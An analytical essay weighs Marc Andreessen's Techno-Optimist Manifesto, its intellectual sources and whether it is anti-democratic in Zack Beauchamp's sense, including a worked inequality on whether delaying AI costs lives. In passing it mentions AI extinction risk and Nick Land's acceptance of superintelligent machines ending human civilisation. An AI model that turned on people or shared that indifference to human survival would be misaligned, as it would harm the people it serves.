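# Zack Beauchamp and Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto

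## What does the manifesto say, and whom does it call enemies?

Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* praises technological growth and attacks the ideas that he thinks hold it back. Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, posted the essay on his firm's website and his Substack newsletter on 16 October 2023. Techno-optimism is the view that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that people should actively pursue it. Techno-optimists disagree about how much steering progress needs, and Andreessen wants very little. The essay is about 5,200 words long and has 15 parts. Much of it is in one-sentence paragraphs, and many sentences begin with "We believe".

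Andreessen co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, in 1993 and later co-founded the browser company Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young technology companies and profits if they grow. AI is central to many of the start-ups he backs, as Guzman noted in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'* (2023). Johnston's *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (2026), a hostile survey of a16z's investments, reports that the firm also helped launch a $100 million super PAC (a committee that can spend without limit on elections) and successfully pushed for an executive order aimed at state AI laws.

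Zack Beauchamp is a senior correspondent at Vox. He covers threats to democracy in the United States and abroad, the populist right, and political ideas, according to Perry World House's profile *Zack Beauchamp*. He also writes On the Right, a newsletter about American conservatism. His book *The Reactionary Spirit* (2024) is about the resistance to democratic ideals that has always accompanied progress toward greater freedom, according to the summary in WNYC's *Democracy's 'Shadow'*. His work therefore bears on whether a text like Andreessen's belongs to that resistance.

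### The June essay and effective accelerationism

Andreessen had made much of the case for AI four months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay of nearly 7,000 words. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, Shin reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (2023). In the essay, Andreessen promises every child an infinitely patient AI tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator. He then addresses five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, produce crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He dismisses the first four as "not actually real" and accepts only the last.

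Andreessen says the fear that AI will cause human extinction rests on a category error. In his view, AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who published the essay with his own notes in the margin, pointed out that Andreessen calls the same program "infinitely compassionate" a few pages earlier and treats it as mere code only when someone raises a danger. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he objects that Andreessen never argues the point and instead calls the people who worry about it a cult.

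The essay also divides advocates of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely fear disaster, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from rules that shut out competitors. The terms come from economists' accounts of Prohibition. Critics soon pointed to Andreessen's own financial interest. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* observed that investors like him stand to gain most if markets alone settle how society uses AI. That is a reason to check his premises carefully, but it doesn't make them false, just as a safety researcher's salary doesn't make the researcher's fears false.

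Andreessen's allegiance to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, became plainer between the two essays. Members of this online movement, which dates from 2022, want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible and oppose those who would slow it, whom they call "decels". The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI. 404 Media noted that Andreessen had "e/acc" in his Twitter profile, and that the manifesto links to two pseudonymous e/acc leaders, who head his closing list of "patron saints". The timing also mattered, because Andreessen was due at Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's AI forum on 24 October, as Axios (2023) reported in its AI+ newsletter the day after the manifesto came out.

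### The argument from growth to abundance

Andreessen's argument starts with the claim that growth is progress and that "everything good is downstream of growth". A society that stops growing, he argues, falls into zero-sum thinking, in which one person can gain only what another loses, and then into infighting and collapse. He says growth can come only from more people, more natural resources, or better technology. By his account, populations in developed countries are shrinking and resource use has sharp physical and political limits, which leaves technology as "the only perpetual source of growth".

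Taken by itself, this argument by elimination shows at most that lasting growth requires new technology. Andreessen goes well past that. He holds that there is no material problem, including those that technology itself has caused, that more technology cannot solve. His support is a list: the Green Revolution ended starvation, electric light ended darkness, vaccines dealt with pandemics. Every entry is a success. Jacobs had already complained of the June essay that anything looks great if its defender lists the successes and never mentions the failures, and Axios noticed that the words "unintended consequences", "global warming" and "climate change" do not occur in the manifesto. (Andreessen does address the environment. He writes that US carbon emissions per person are lower than a century ago, and that technologically stagnant societies ruin nature.)

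Andreessen next argues that markets are the best way to direct technology. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he reasons that knowledge of what people want and what things cost is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. Prices combine this knowledge, while a central planner, far from both buyer and seller, "knows nothing". Markets also discipline sellers, since a firm that displeases its customers must change or close. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that creators of a technology keep about 2 percent of its economic value, while the other 98 percent goes to everyone else. He rounds this ratio of 49 to 1 up to 50 to 1 and calls it "inherently philanthropic".

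The Nordhaus estimate measures how the gains from innovation are divided, not the damage a product may do to people who neither make nor buy it. Axios criticized Andreessen's account of markets for this reason, saying it overlooks nonfinancial harms. Andreessen doesn't oppose all public spending. He sees no conflict between profits and "a social welfare system that protects the vulnerable", because markets create the wealth that pays for it. But he opposes a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into farmed animals.

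Technology and markets together form what he calls, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Nick Land, the "techno-capital machine". It works as a loop:

1. Specialisation and new tools push prices down.
2. Lower prices leave buyers with money to spare.
3. They spend it on other things, since human wants have no end.
4. The new demand draws in entrepreneurs, who create new products, new jobs and further tools.

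Andreessen believes this spiral has been running for hundreds of years. He also believes in "accelerationism", which he defines as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". The two beliefs seem to conflict, since a spiral that climbs by itself should need no pushing. They fit together if somebody is holding the spiral back, so the enemies he names in the later pages are part of his argument as well as his rhetoric.

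Andreessen treats intelligence and energy as the loop's most important inputs, because intelligence supplies ideas and energy supplies the power to carry them out. He wants to put the two into "a positive feedback loop, and drive them both to infinity". He would raise everyone's energy consumption to the level of the rich countries, then multiply the rich countries' use by 1,000, then raise everyone else to that new level. He says nuclear fission would do this without emissions, and fusion will follow. He expects goods to become nearly free as intelligence and energy do, until a physical object costs as little as a pencil. He measures abundance by falling prices, because a lower price is as good as a raise for everyone who buys.

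Andreessen argues that abundance supports more people, 50 billion or more on Earth and others on further planets, and that more people have more ideas. He had earlier set population growth aside as a dwindling source of economic growth, but here he treats it as a result of technology. He heads the next part "Not Utopia, But Close Enough" and insists that his philosophy is "material", not political. Meyer (2023) rejected both denials in the title of a column, *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

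### Why slowing AI becomes "a form of murder"

AI is especially important in this scheme because it produces one of the two inputs. Andreessen calls it a "universal problem solver" and lists causes of death that it could remove, from car crashes to pandemics to friendly fire in war. He therefore argues that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls the deaths that the delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

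In its headline, 404 Media reported that Andreessen said this about AI regulation. The word he used, "deceleration", is broader and covers both laws and a company's decision to spend six more weeks testing a model.

The conclusion needs a premise that Andreessen leaves unstated: that the lives faster AI can be expected to save outnumber the lives it can be expected to cost. A little algebra shows how much hangs on it. Suppose AI would save $b$ lives a year, and a delay of $t$ years would lower by $r$ the probability of a catastrophe that kills $N$ people. Ignoring every other effect, the delay costs lives on balance only if

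$$bt > rN.$$

To use invented numbers, if a one-year delay means that a million people die who would have been saved, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, the two sides balance when $r$ is 1 in 8,000. Anyone who thinks the delay would reduce the risk by more than that must conclude, by Andreessen's own way of counting, that *refusing* to slow down leads to more expected deaths. Andreessen also values a future of 50 billion people or more, so he would have to count at least some of them among the losses from extinction, which lowers the threshold further.

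For Andreessen, $r$ is zero or near it, because he decided in June that AI cannot want to kill anyone. That covers an AI that turns on people of its own accord, but not people who use AI to kill, the one danger he had not dismissed. So the premise may well hold for some delays and fail for others, depending on the system and on how the extra time is used, and "any deceleration" is far too strong. "Murder" is a further stretch, because most people distinguish killing someone from delaying the invention that would have saved them, and Andreessen gives no reason to drop the distinction.

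### The enemies

Near the end of the manifesto, Andreessen writes, "We have enemies." He claims that society has suffered "a mass demoralization campaign for six decades" against technology and life. He lists twelve names that he says the campaign has used, each in quotation marks.

| Name in the manifesto | What it ordinarily means |
|---|---|
| "existential risk" | The danger of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, here mainly from AI |
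| "sustainability" | Meeting present needs without leaving later generations worse off |
| "ESG" | Environmental, social and governance standards by which investors judge companies |
| "Sustainable Development Goals" | Seventeen goals that UN member states adopted in 2015, on poverty, health, climate and more |
| "social responsibility" | The idea that companies owe society something beyond profit |
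| "stakeholder capitalism" | The view that managers should serve workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders |
| "Precautionary Principle" | The rule that makers should hold back a new technology until they show that it is safe enough |
| "trust and safety" | The work of online platforms against abuse, fraud and harmful content |
| "tech ethics" | The study of what technologists ought and ought not to build |
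| "risk management" | Spotting possible losses in advance and limiting them |
| "de-growth" | A movement to shrink production and consumption for ecological and social reasons |
| "the limits of growth" | The thesis that a finite planet caps economic expansion |

The ideas Andreessen groups into one campaign are very different. De-growth does oppose what he wants, but risk management is routine at any bank or insurer. He traces many of the ideas to Communism, which is an odd source for stakeholder capitalism, a theory of how to run private companies. He offers no evidence that supporters of these ideas act together.

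Andreessen then gives a second list, in sentences that begin "Our enemy is". It opens with stagnation and hostility to merit and ambition, then turns to statism, authoritarianism, central planning and socialism. It also includes bureaucracy and "vetocracy", meaning rule by whoever can block a decision. Andreessen names corruption, monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture (when a public agency serves the interests of the firms it oversees), all of which many regulators also oppose. He adds decayed institutions, "speech control and thought control", and credentialed experts who are "unelected, and unaccountable". The list ends with Nietzsche's Last Man, a figure of comfortable mediocrity who takes no risks.

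Only two of the twelve names, de-growth and the precautionary principle, recur in this second list. Andreessen discusses the principle at some length. He says it was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, calls it "deeply immoral", and wants to "jettison it with extreme prejudice".

The manifesto never uses the phrase "AI safety", which refers to work that aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, but it takes only a small inference to read that work into its list of enemies. "Existential risk" covers the researchers who fear that AI could end humanity, and "deceleration", from the second list, covers anyone who wants a pause. "Trust and safety" is also relevant, because Andreessen had argued in June that the same narrow elite was carrying its fight over social media content into AI under the label "AI alignment". (Researchers in the field generally use "alignment" for getting an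 AI system to pursue the aims its designers intend, which is a different problem from policing speech.) Andreessen also wrote that "AI safety expert" is one of several job titles whose holders "are paid to be doomers".

Andreessen writes that "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas." Some reports left out this distinction. Axios, for example, listed "people who work on" stakeholder capitalism among his stated enemies, though the manifesto names only the idea. But Andreessen doesn't separate the ideas very clearly from the people who hold them. He describes those people as "captured" and sick with resentment, and as needing help out of a "self-imposed labyrinth of pain". It is also hard to call the result of a policy murder without implying something about the people who chose it.

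The sharpest early objection to the list of enemies came from a commentary otherwise friendly to Andreessen's case. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* said he would have made a powerful argument, that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation itself, had he stopped before the enemies. Instead he condemned tech ethics and trust and safety, though his firm has a written code of ethics and he sat on the board of Meta, Facebook's owner, which employs a large trust-and-safety workforce. Axios took the quotation marks around these terms to mean that he finds the concepts acceptable and objects only when governments and companies carry them too far.

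That charitable reading fits "trust and safety" fairly well. In the June essay, Andreessen conceded that every platform will restrict some content, such as child pornography and incitement to violence, but argued that once a framework for restriction exists, pressure groups will always demand more. The charitable reading cannot be right about the precautionary principle, which he wants to abolish outright. He doesn't explain how to judge when the other things he names have gone too far, and Axios worried that readers inclined to ignore ethics and risk altogether would use the list as an excuse.

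## Which thinkers does the manifesto draw on?

The manifesto has no footnotes. "In lieu of detailed endnotes and citations", Andreessen closes with the names of 56 "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism" and promises that anyone who reads their work will become a techno-optimist too. The list is in alphabetical order by first name. That probably explains why two e/acc leaders come first, since the @ sign in their Twitter handles sorts ahead of the letters. A rough count by main occupation looks like this, though several people would fit in more than one row:

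| Occupation | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20 | Adam Smith, Milton Friedman, William Nordhaus |
| Journalists, editors and political writers | 12 | James Burnham, Virginia Postrel, Stewart Brand |
| Scientists and mathematicians | 5 | Ada Lovelace, Richard Feynman |
| Philosophers and scholars of religion | 5 | Friedrich Nietzsche, Bertrand Russell, Nick Land |
| Historians and scholars of business or technology | 5 | Frederick Jackson Turner, Clayton Christensen |
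| Engineers and inventors | 3 | Doug Engelbart, Ray Kurzweil |
| Twitter accounts | 3 | @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord |
| Artists and poets | 2 | Andy Warhol, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti |
| Fictional characters | 1 | John Galt, from Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* |

More than a third of the 56 people listed are economists, mostly defenders of free markets. Marinetti and Land, who have drawn the most criticism, are not typical. The 56 also differ in their politics. Russell was a socialist who campaigned against nuclear weapons, Brad DeLong worked in Bill Clinton's Treasury, and Nordhaus won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change and favours a carbon tax.

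Two less conspicuous names are more relevant to democracy. Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian economist and sociologist, saw history as one elite replacing another. He regarded the parliamentary democracy of his day as a cover for rule by the rich and by the politicians who flattered voters. Mussolini's government named him to the Senate in the year he died, though he urged it to leave the press free. James Burnham (1905–1987), an American Trotskyist who became a conservative, drew on Pareto in *The Machiavellians* (1943) to argue that an organised minority governs every society, whatever its constitution. Burnham still valued democracy in the narrower sense of freedom to oppose the rulers in public, because he thought everyone else is freer when rival elites can attack each other.

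Andreessen quotes neither of them, but his complaint about credentialed experts who are "unelected, and unaccountable" resembles Burnham's earlier account of a managerial class that takes power from owners. It is an odd complaint for an enemy of democracy to make, though, because it faults the experts for being unelected.

### Hayek and the price of tin

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) contributes the most to the manifesto's reasoning. He argued that prices combine scattered knowledge, and his clearest example comes from his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a valuable new use for tin, it becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers who can manage with less tin buy less, others switch to substitutes, and the makers of those substitutes adjust in turn. Hardly any of them need to know why the price went up.

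A planner who wanted the same result would have to ask every user how much tin they could do without and what that would cost them. Much of that knowledge isn't recorded anywhere, and some of it doesn't exist until a higher price makes people look for an alternative. By the time the planner had collected the rest, conditions would have changed.

Hayek's point that planners lack knowledge of particular circumstances is a strong argument against planning production from the centre, but Andreessen overstates it when he writes that the centre "knows nothing". In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Hayek granted that a well-chosen body of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he also accepted that a state can ban poisonous substances or limit working hours without destroying competition, provided the benefits exceed the costs. Because prices leave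 out harm to outsiders, his argument doesn't rule out safety rules, but it does favour rules that leave firms room to find their own methods.

The political scientist Henry Farrell sees irony in the manifesto's choice of Hayek as a saint. In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, Farrell (2023) recounts how Hayek fiercely attacked the followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon, who believed that an elite with engineering knowledge could remake society on rational lines. Hayek called this belief the "religion of the engineers". Farrell thinks Andreessen has revived it with markets in place of the state, and that both versions treat opponents of a small, self-appointed elite as enemies of progress.

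In Hayek's account, a market has no set goal because nobody knows in advance what people will want, yet Andreessen sets a thousandfold increase in energy as a target. He also writes that "Nixon was right" about Project Independence, a central government plan that he describes as President Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear plants by the year 2000. Andreessen could answer that he counts "social engineering" among his enemies and that nobody directs a market, but his own goals make that answer harder to accept.

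Farrell also notes, following the political theorist Corey Robin, that Hayek gave rich elites a crucial role in guiding progress. So even Hayek, the most respectable of Andreessen's main sources, has ideas that suit founders' ambitions.

### Marinetti's sentence

Andreessen introduces his most notorious borrowing as a paraphrase of "a manifesto of a different time and place" and doesn't identify it. The blog Global Nerdy (2023) did so two days later. The words come from the 1909 manifesto in which the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti founded Futurism, an artistic movement that worshipped speed and machines. In the translation that Global Nerdy used, the two passages run in parallel:

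| Marinetti, 1909 | Andreessen, 2023 |
|---|---|
| "There is no longer any beauty except the struggle." | "Beauty exists only in struggle." |
| Art that "lacks a sense of aggression can never be a masterpiece" | "There is no masterpiece that has not an aggressive character." |
| *Poetry* is "a violent assault upon the forces of the unknown" | *Technology* must be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown" |
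| Its aim is "making them prostrate themselves at the feet of mankind" | Its aim is "to force them to bow before man" |

Andreessen's one important change is to replace Marinetti's "poetry" with "technology." This makes the violence less obviously figurative, since a machine, unlike a poem, can injure someone. In both versions, though, the target is the unknown, not a group of people.

Andreessen borrows the mood of Marinetti's *The Futurist Manifesto* (1909) as well as a sentence from it. Marinetti opens by praising danger, energy and courage, then "aggressive action", then the beauty of a racing car. Andreessen lists "ambition, aggression, persistence, relentlessness" among his values and celebrates the "eros of the train, the car".

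Andreessen left out the uglier parts of Marinetti's manifesto, which also proposed to glorify militarism, "scorn for woman" and war as "the sole hygiene of the world", according to Modernist Commons' *The Futurist Manifesto*. The Futurists campaigned for Italy to invade Libya and to enter the First World War. Andreessen comes close to reversing Marinetti's view of war. He writes that the ultimate moral defence of markets is that they turn people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions" to peaceful work, and that building technology can absorb the human drive to gain territory.

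In 1919 Marinetti co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto, the programme of the movement Mussolini had just founded. It demanded votes for women, an eight-hour day and a heavy tax on capital, and Mussolini's dictatorship later abandoned much of it. Marinetti's role in writing it is therefore weak evidence of his attitude to the dictatorship, and his later conduct is better evidence. The historian Ernest Ialongo, whose account *The Fascist-Futurist Challenge* finds compelling, describes Marinetti travelling as a spokesman for the regime, recruiting for its colonial war in Ethiopia, and fighting there himself at 58.

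### Supermen and Last Men

Part of Marinetti's talent was turning the thought of Nietzsche and others into manifestos and publicity stunts, according to the London Review of Books' *Selected Poems and Related Prose*. Andreessen also draws on Nietzsche directly. His heading "Becoming Technological Supermen" echoes the *Übermensch* of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883–85), a being who overcomes ordinary humanity and creates new values. Andreessen ends his list of enemies with the *Übermensch*'s opposite, the Last Man. The manifesto's longest quotation describes Last Men who work only to pass the time, find both wealth and poverty too much trouble, and blink contentedly because they have "discovered happiness".

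City Journal, a free-market think tank's magazine, argues that Nietzsche would almost certainly have rejected Andreessen's optimism as Christianity in secular dress, with technologists building the Kingdom of Heaven on Earth. It adds that the Last Man is himself a product of technological abundance. In support, it quotes a remark from *The Will to Power* that treats "progress", like Christianity, as a remedy that hastens exhaustion. Editors assembled that book from Nietzsche's notebooks, so it is weaker evidence than anything he published. But the passage Andreessen quotes raises the same problem for him, because the Last Men live in comfort.

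The difficulty shows in Andreessen's own examples. He quotes Andy Warhol's delight that the president and the "bum on the corner" drink the same Coke, and adds that the same is true of the browser and the chatbot. Later he quotes Nietzsche's disgust at a herd in which "Everyone wants the same; everyone is the same". He responds that abundance should free people to strive. He says people were meant to be useful and proud, and he ranks the satisfaction of building something above wealth and fame. This hope is coherent, but he never explains what would keep people striving once every object is as cheap as a pencil.

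Other critics think the manifesto does draw on Nietzsche, and they object to it. Jacobin's *Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" Is Just Old-School Reactionary Elitism* argues that Andreessen draws heavily on Nietzsche and Hayek to repackage an old right-wing elitism. The Conversation's *A new Silicon Valley manifesto reveals the bleak, dangerous philosophy* (2023) notes that he once described his investing as "funding imperial, will-to-power people".

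Just after the line about rich and poor, Nietzsche asks who still wants to rule and who still wants to obey, and replies that both are too burdensome. Andreessen replaces this passage with an ellipsis, keeping Nietzsche's contempt for sameness but dropping his regret that nobody commands any more. He also lets anyone with "a positive attitude and a cheap laptop" become a superman, which Nietzsche would hardly have done, since he expected greatness only from a few.

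### Nick Land's machine

Andreessen adopts the vocabulary of the British philosopher Nick Land but contradicts his meaning. Land taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and won a cult following there. According to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, Land's 1994 essay "Meltdown" begins with the Earth "captured by a technocapital singularity". Land argues that economic and technical systems amplify each other until capitalism works like what Epoch Magazine calls an "autonomous inhuman circuit". He sees governments, firms and people as mere effects of this process.

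Andreessen keeps Land's self-amplifying loop but reverses the relation between people and machines. He writes that the techno-capital machine "works for us" and may be "the most pro-human thing there is". City Journal observes that this completely inverts Land's view, in which the machine only uses humans to create its digital successors, and suspects that Andreessen knows it. When asked whether human experience mattered, Land said he didn't see why it should receive "any special priority".

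Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder depends on machines continuing to serve people. He needs an argument for that, and Land, from whom he borrows the idea of the "techno-capital machine", believes the opposite. Land broadly shares the safety researchers' forecast that superintelligent machines could end human civilisation, but unlike them he does not object to that outcome.

Andreessen may have picked up the phrase "techno-capital machine" from e/acc. A founder of the movement used it in a Twitter discussion with him seven months before the manifesto, transcribed as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). The founder spoke of contributing to the machine instead of handing the keys to "a few hall monitors". The movement's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* start from thermodynamics, with the idea that life arose because matter rearranges itself to extract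 energy from its surroundings. Andreessen shares the enthusiasm for energy but justifies it by what energy gives people, such as light, warmth and safety.

Land's later politics are openly hostile to democracy. The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* connects him with the "Dark Enlightenment", a movement of online right-wingers sceptical of liberal democracy. In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona writes that Land and the blogger Curtis Yarvin despised egalitarianism and attacked "the Cathedral", their name for the universities, media, non-profits and bureaucracies they accused of obstructing acceleration. Andreessen similarly counts an ivory tower and decayed institutions "blocking progress" among his enemies, but many conservatives and libertarians who have never read Land say the same about universities and civil servants, so the resemblance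 doesn't show where Andreessen got the idea.

### Does a fascist's sentence make a text fascist?

Some critics base their arguments on the thinkers the manifesto names. Third Bit (2026), a blog, uses the citations of Marinetti and Land to make a charge of "technofascism". The Chicago Booth podcast *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?* first discusses JD Vance's advice, on a 2021 podcast, that Trump should replace civil servants and defy the courts. It then presents Andreessen's passage on techno-capital as evidence that the same thinking had reached Silicon Valley.

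Listing Marinetti does not by itself make Andreessen a fascist, since by the same reasoning listing Russell would make him a socialist. Andreessen also writes that technologically strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace" and that technologically weak ones lose to autocratic rivals. Drezner, in *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, an otherwise uneasy commentary, found nothing objectionable in that paragraph. The Conversation presented its phrases about economic, cultural and military strength as the basis of a technocracy that Andreessen secretly wants, but in context they describe what makes liberal democracies strong.

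Hayek supplies Andreessen's only explanation of why markets outperform planners. Land gives him a name for his loop, but Andreessen could build the loop without him from David Ricardo on trade, Milton Friedman on endless wants and Ray Kurzweil on accelerating returns, all of whom he cites. Marinetti contributes some of the martial tone but none of the argument's premises.

The manifesto depends more on Nietzsche. Andreessen says that people who hold the ideas he opposes suffer from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's term for the bitterness that leads the weak to redefine strength as wickedness. He uses this to explain why so many people resist something he thinks benefits everyone. It lets him treat their objections as symptoms of bitterness, but a bitter person's objection can still be correct. Of all the ideas he borrows, this one has the most bearing on democracy, which requires citizens to answer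 their opponents' objections even when they would rather explain them away.

Andreessen's use of Marinetti's sentence isn't quite harmless either. He knew it came from another manifesto but didn't name it, and he then told readers that Marinetti's work would make them techno-optimists, without saying which parts to skip.

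## How does Beauchamp's account of anti-democratic politics apply to the manifesto?

Searches found no Vox article by Beauchamp about the manifesto, so the comparison between his theory and Andreessen's text is this report's own. The theory comes from *The Reactionary Spirit*, in which he asks why democracies keep producing movements that try to undo them.

Beauchamp starts from the principle that citizens are equals and should have an equal say in government. That principle threatens anyone whose position depends on inequality, because the people below them can use votes and rights to change the social order. Those who value the old order can accept defeat and try to win the next election, or they can turn against democracy, an impulse Beauchamp calls the reactionary spirit. So in his sense, someone who opposes a particular move toward equality is a reactionary only if they would give up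 democracy to prevent it.

Open opposition to democracy is unpopular, so reactionaries usually claim to be defending it. After Reconstruction, Southern US states kept holding elections but used poll taxes and literacy tests to stop most Black citizens from voting. Beauchamp's recent cases include India, Israel and Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's governments held regular elections while tilting the media and the electoral rules in their favour.

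A Vox article by Beauchamp gives an idea of what he counts as a warning sign of anti-democratic politics. In it, he described a discussion in which the blogger Curtis Yarvin, the political theorist Patrick Deneen and others praised Trump for consolidating power over the executive branch. He objected that the speakers ignored or mocked concerns about legality and democracy, and that nobody dismissed Yarvin's authoritarian provocations.

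### A hierarchy of builders

Beauchamp's theory fits the manifesto only if Andreessen is defending a hierarchy that democracy threatens. The most likely one has founders and investors at the top, since they now decide which technologies to build. Andreessen admires "the great technologists and industrialists", and he lists hostility to merit and greatness among his enemies. Laws on AI would take some decisions away from founders and investors, and he attributes the wish for such laws to resentment.

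Beauchamp's account, however, applies only loosely to the manifesto. His main cases involve hierarchies of race, religion or caste, in which birth largely determines a person's place. Andreessen rejects those hierarchies, writing that technology is indifferent to ethnicity, religion, gender and political views, and he wants to make everyone rich. Someone can believe that the best engineers deserve wealth and admiration and still think they should each have only one vote.

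Andreessen's praise of liberal democracies doesn't show whether the manifesto is anti-democratic, because on Beauchamp's account an enemy of democracy would probably praise it too. But if we dismiss friendly remarks as disguise while counting hostile ones as evidence, nothing in a text could count against the charge. A better test is whether the writer proposes to weaken elections, courts or the rights of opponents, as the Southern states did with their poll taxes. Andreessen doesn't propose this in the manifesto.

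Ten days after the manifesto came out, New York Times columnist Ezra Klein used the word "reactionary" in a different sense. In a passage reproduced on the blog New Savanna (2023), he called Andreessen's outlook "reactionary futurism", meaning a mix of a reactionary's gloom about modern society and a futurist's high hopes for what comes next. According to The American Conservative, Klein found it more of a "vibe" than an argument.

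Klein's label, "reactionary futurist", suits much of the manifesto. Andreessen says people "properly glorified" technology for hundreds of years "until recently", and he mourns institutions that were once vital. But he also names "blind deference to tradition" as an enemy, and he wants to restore an old pride in technology, not an old social order. Klein's label also describes how someone feels about the present and the future, whereas Beauchamp's theory concerns what someone would do to democracy, so the label could fit someone who loses an election and accepts the result.

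### Regulation, majorities and elections

Critics who call the manifesto anti-democratic may mean that Andreessen opposes regulation, that he opposes letting majorities decide about technology, or that he opposes elections. To see the difference, suppose candidates who promise to slow AI win an election and the new Congress passes a one-year pause on training more powerful models.

| Claim | What someone who holds it would say about the pause | Support in the manifesto |
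|---|---|---|
| Opposition to regulation | The law is a mistake, and Congress should repeal it. | Strong: Andreessen condemns "deceleration" and the precautionary principle. |
| Opposition to majority decisions about technology | Congress had no right to decide this, however people voted. | Some: a few passages suggest it, but he never states it. |
| Opposition to elections | Voters should not choose who governs. | None: he criticises experts for being "unelected". |

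Opposition to regulation is ordinary in a democracy. When President Biden signed an executive order on AI two weeks after the manifesto came out, Andreessen attacked it on Twitter, The American Conservative reported. By publicly criticizing an elected president's policy, he was taking part in democratic politics.

Techno-optimism seems to be political, although Andreessen insists it isn't. Tech Policy Press' *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism* calls his claim ludicrous because techno-optimists have demanded particular policies since at least the 1990s, even if they don't all support one party. Anyone who wants to abolish the precautionary principle also wants different laws, but a philosophy can be political without being anti-democratic.

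The best evidence that Andreessen opposes majority decisions is a passage on nuclear power. He writes that the bad ideas that "effectively outlawed fission" will try to outlaw fusion as well, and adds, "We should not let them." Voters imposed some of the restrictions on fission. Austrians voted in 1978 against opening a newly completed nuclear plant, and Oregonians voted in 1980 to block new plants until the country had a permanent nuclear waste site and the state's voters gave their approval. Andreessen may mean that techno-optimists should win the next such vote, or that no such vote should count. He doesn't say which, though he also writes that Americans can build Nixon's thousand reactors "anytime we decide we want to", which sounds like a public decision.

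Andreessen calls preventable deaths from slower AI "a form of murder," a claim that would also limit what a majority may decide. Constitutional democracies forbid some acts even when a majority supports them, and killing innocent people is the clearest example. If slowing AI were murder, Congress would have no more right to order a pause than to order an execution without trial. Andreessen never draws this conclusion, and it would be no stronger than his claim that delay is murder.

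Andreessen also leaves voters out of his account of what keeps institutions accountable. He writes that every centralised institution not subject to market discipline has the motto "We don't care, because we don't have to." A legislature is not subject to market discipline, but its members have to care because voters can remove them.

Markets also give people unequal influence. A customer who spends $1,000 has ten times the influence of one who spends $100, and a person who buys nothing has none. One of the a16z investments Johnston lists is a platform that hosts thousands of AI models for making deepfakes, or fabricated images of real people, and 96 percent of these models target identifiable women. The women can't discipline the platform by taking their business elsewhere, because they were never its customers, so they depend on laws and courts for protection.

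Andreessen gives politics a role near the end of the manifesto, where he writes that material abundance "opens the space for religion, for politics" and for choices about how to live. People may then use politics to decide how to live with the products of technology, but he leaves unclear whether they may also use it to decide what to build. In *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, published in Programmable Mutter, Farrell writes of an "understandable desire" to escape criticism and the frustrations of ordinary politics. The manifesto is closer to an expression of that desire than to a plan to overthrow democracy. Andreessen hopes that growth will make many political conflicts unnecessary, and he says little about what should happen when it doesn't.

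Andreessen mentions elections in the manifesto only when he complains about unelected experts, which counts against reading him as an opponent of elections. But the complaint also applies to founders and investors. In a January 2025 interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen*, he suggested "who can get who fired" as a good shorthand for power. Voters can replace the president who appoints the head of a regulatory agency, but they have no such power over the head of a start-up or a venture capital firm, although Andreessen said in the same interview that a chief executive has trouble surviving an attack from the Senate.

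The Atlantic (2024) goes further and calls the ideology of Silicon Valley's leaders "authoritarian technocracy". Andreessen says he opposes technocracy, or rule by experts, though he trusts engineers and entrepreneurs far more than officials and academics. The Atlantic bases its charge partly on conduct, including the damage it says Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and Twitter have done to individual rights and democracy. A company can do such damage in pursuit of profit even if nobody there wants authoritarian rule, so the charge needs separate evidence of what its leaders believe.

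Whether Andreessen accepts that a majority may slow AI would matter most if voters wanted it slowed. If he merely opposes regulation, he would then have to change their minds. But if he thinks no majority may slow AI, he would have a reason to keep their wishes from becoming law even if he failed to persuade them.

### The iron law of oligarchy

Since the manifesto, Andreessen has spoken more directly about democracy, mostly through the ideas of Robert Michels (1876–1936), a German sociologist who settled in Italy. In *Political Parties* (1911), Michels studied socialist parties and trade unions, above all the German Social Democrats, because they were officially committed to equality. He reasoned that if even these organisations had a ruling group, any large organisation would.

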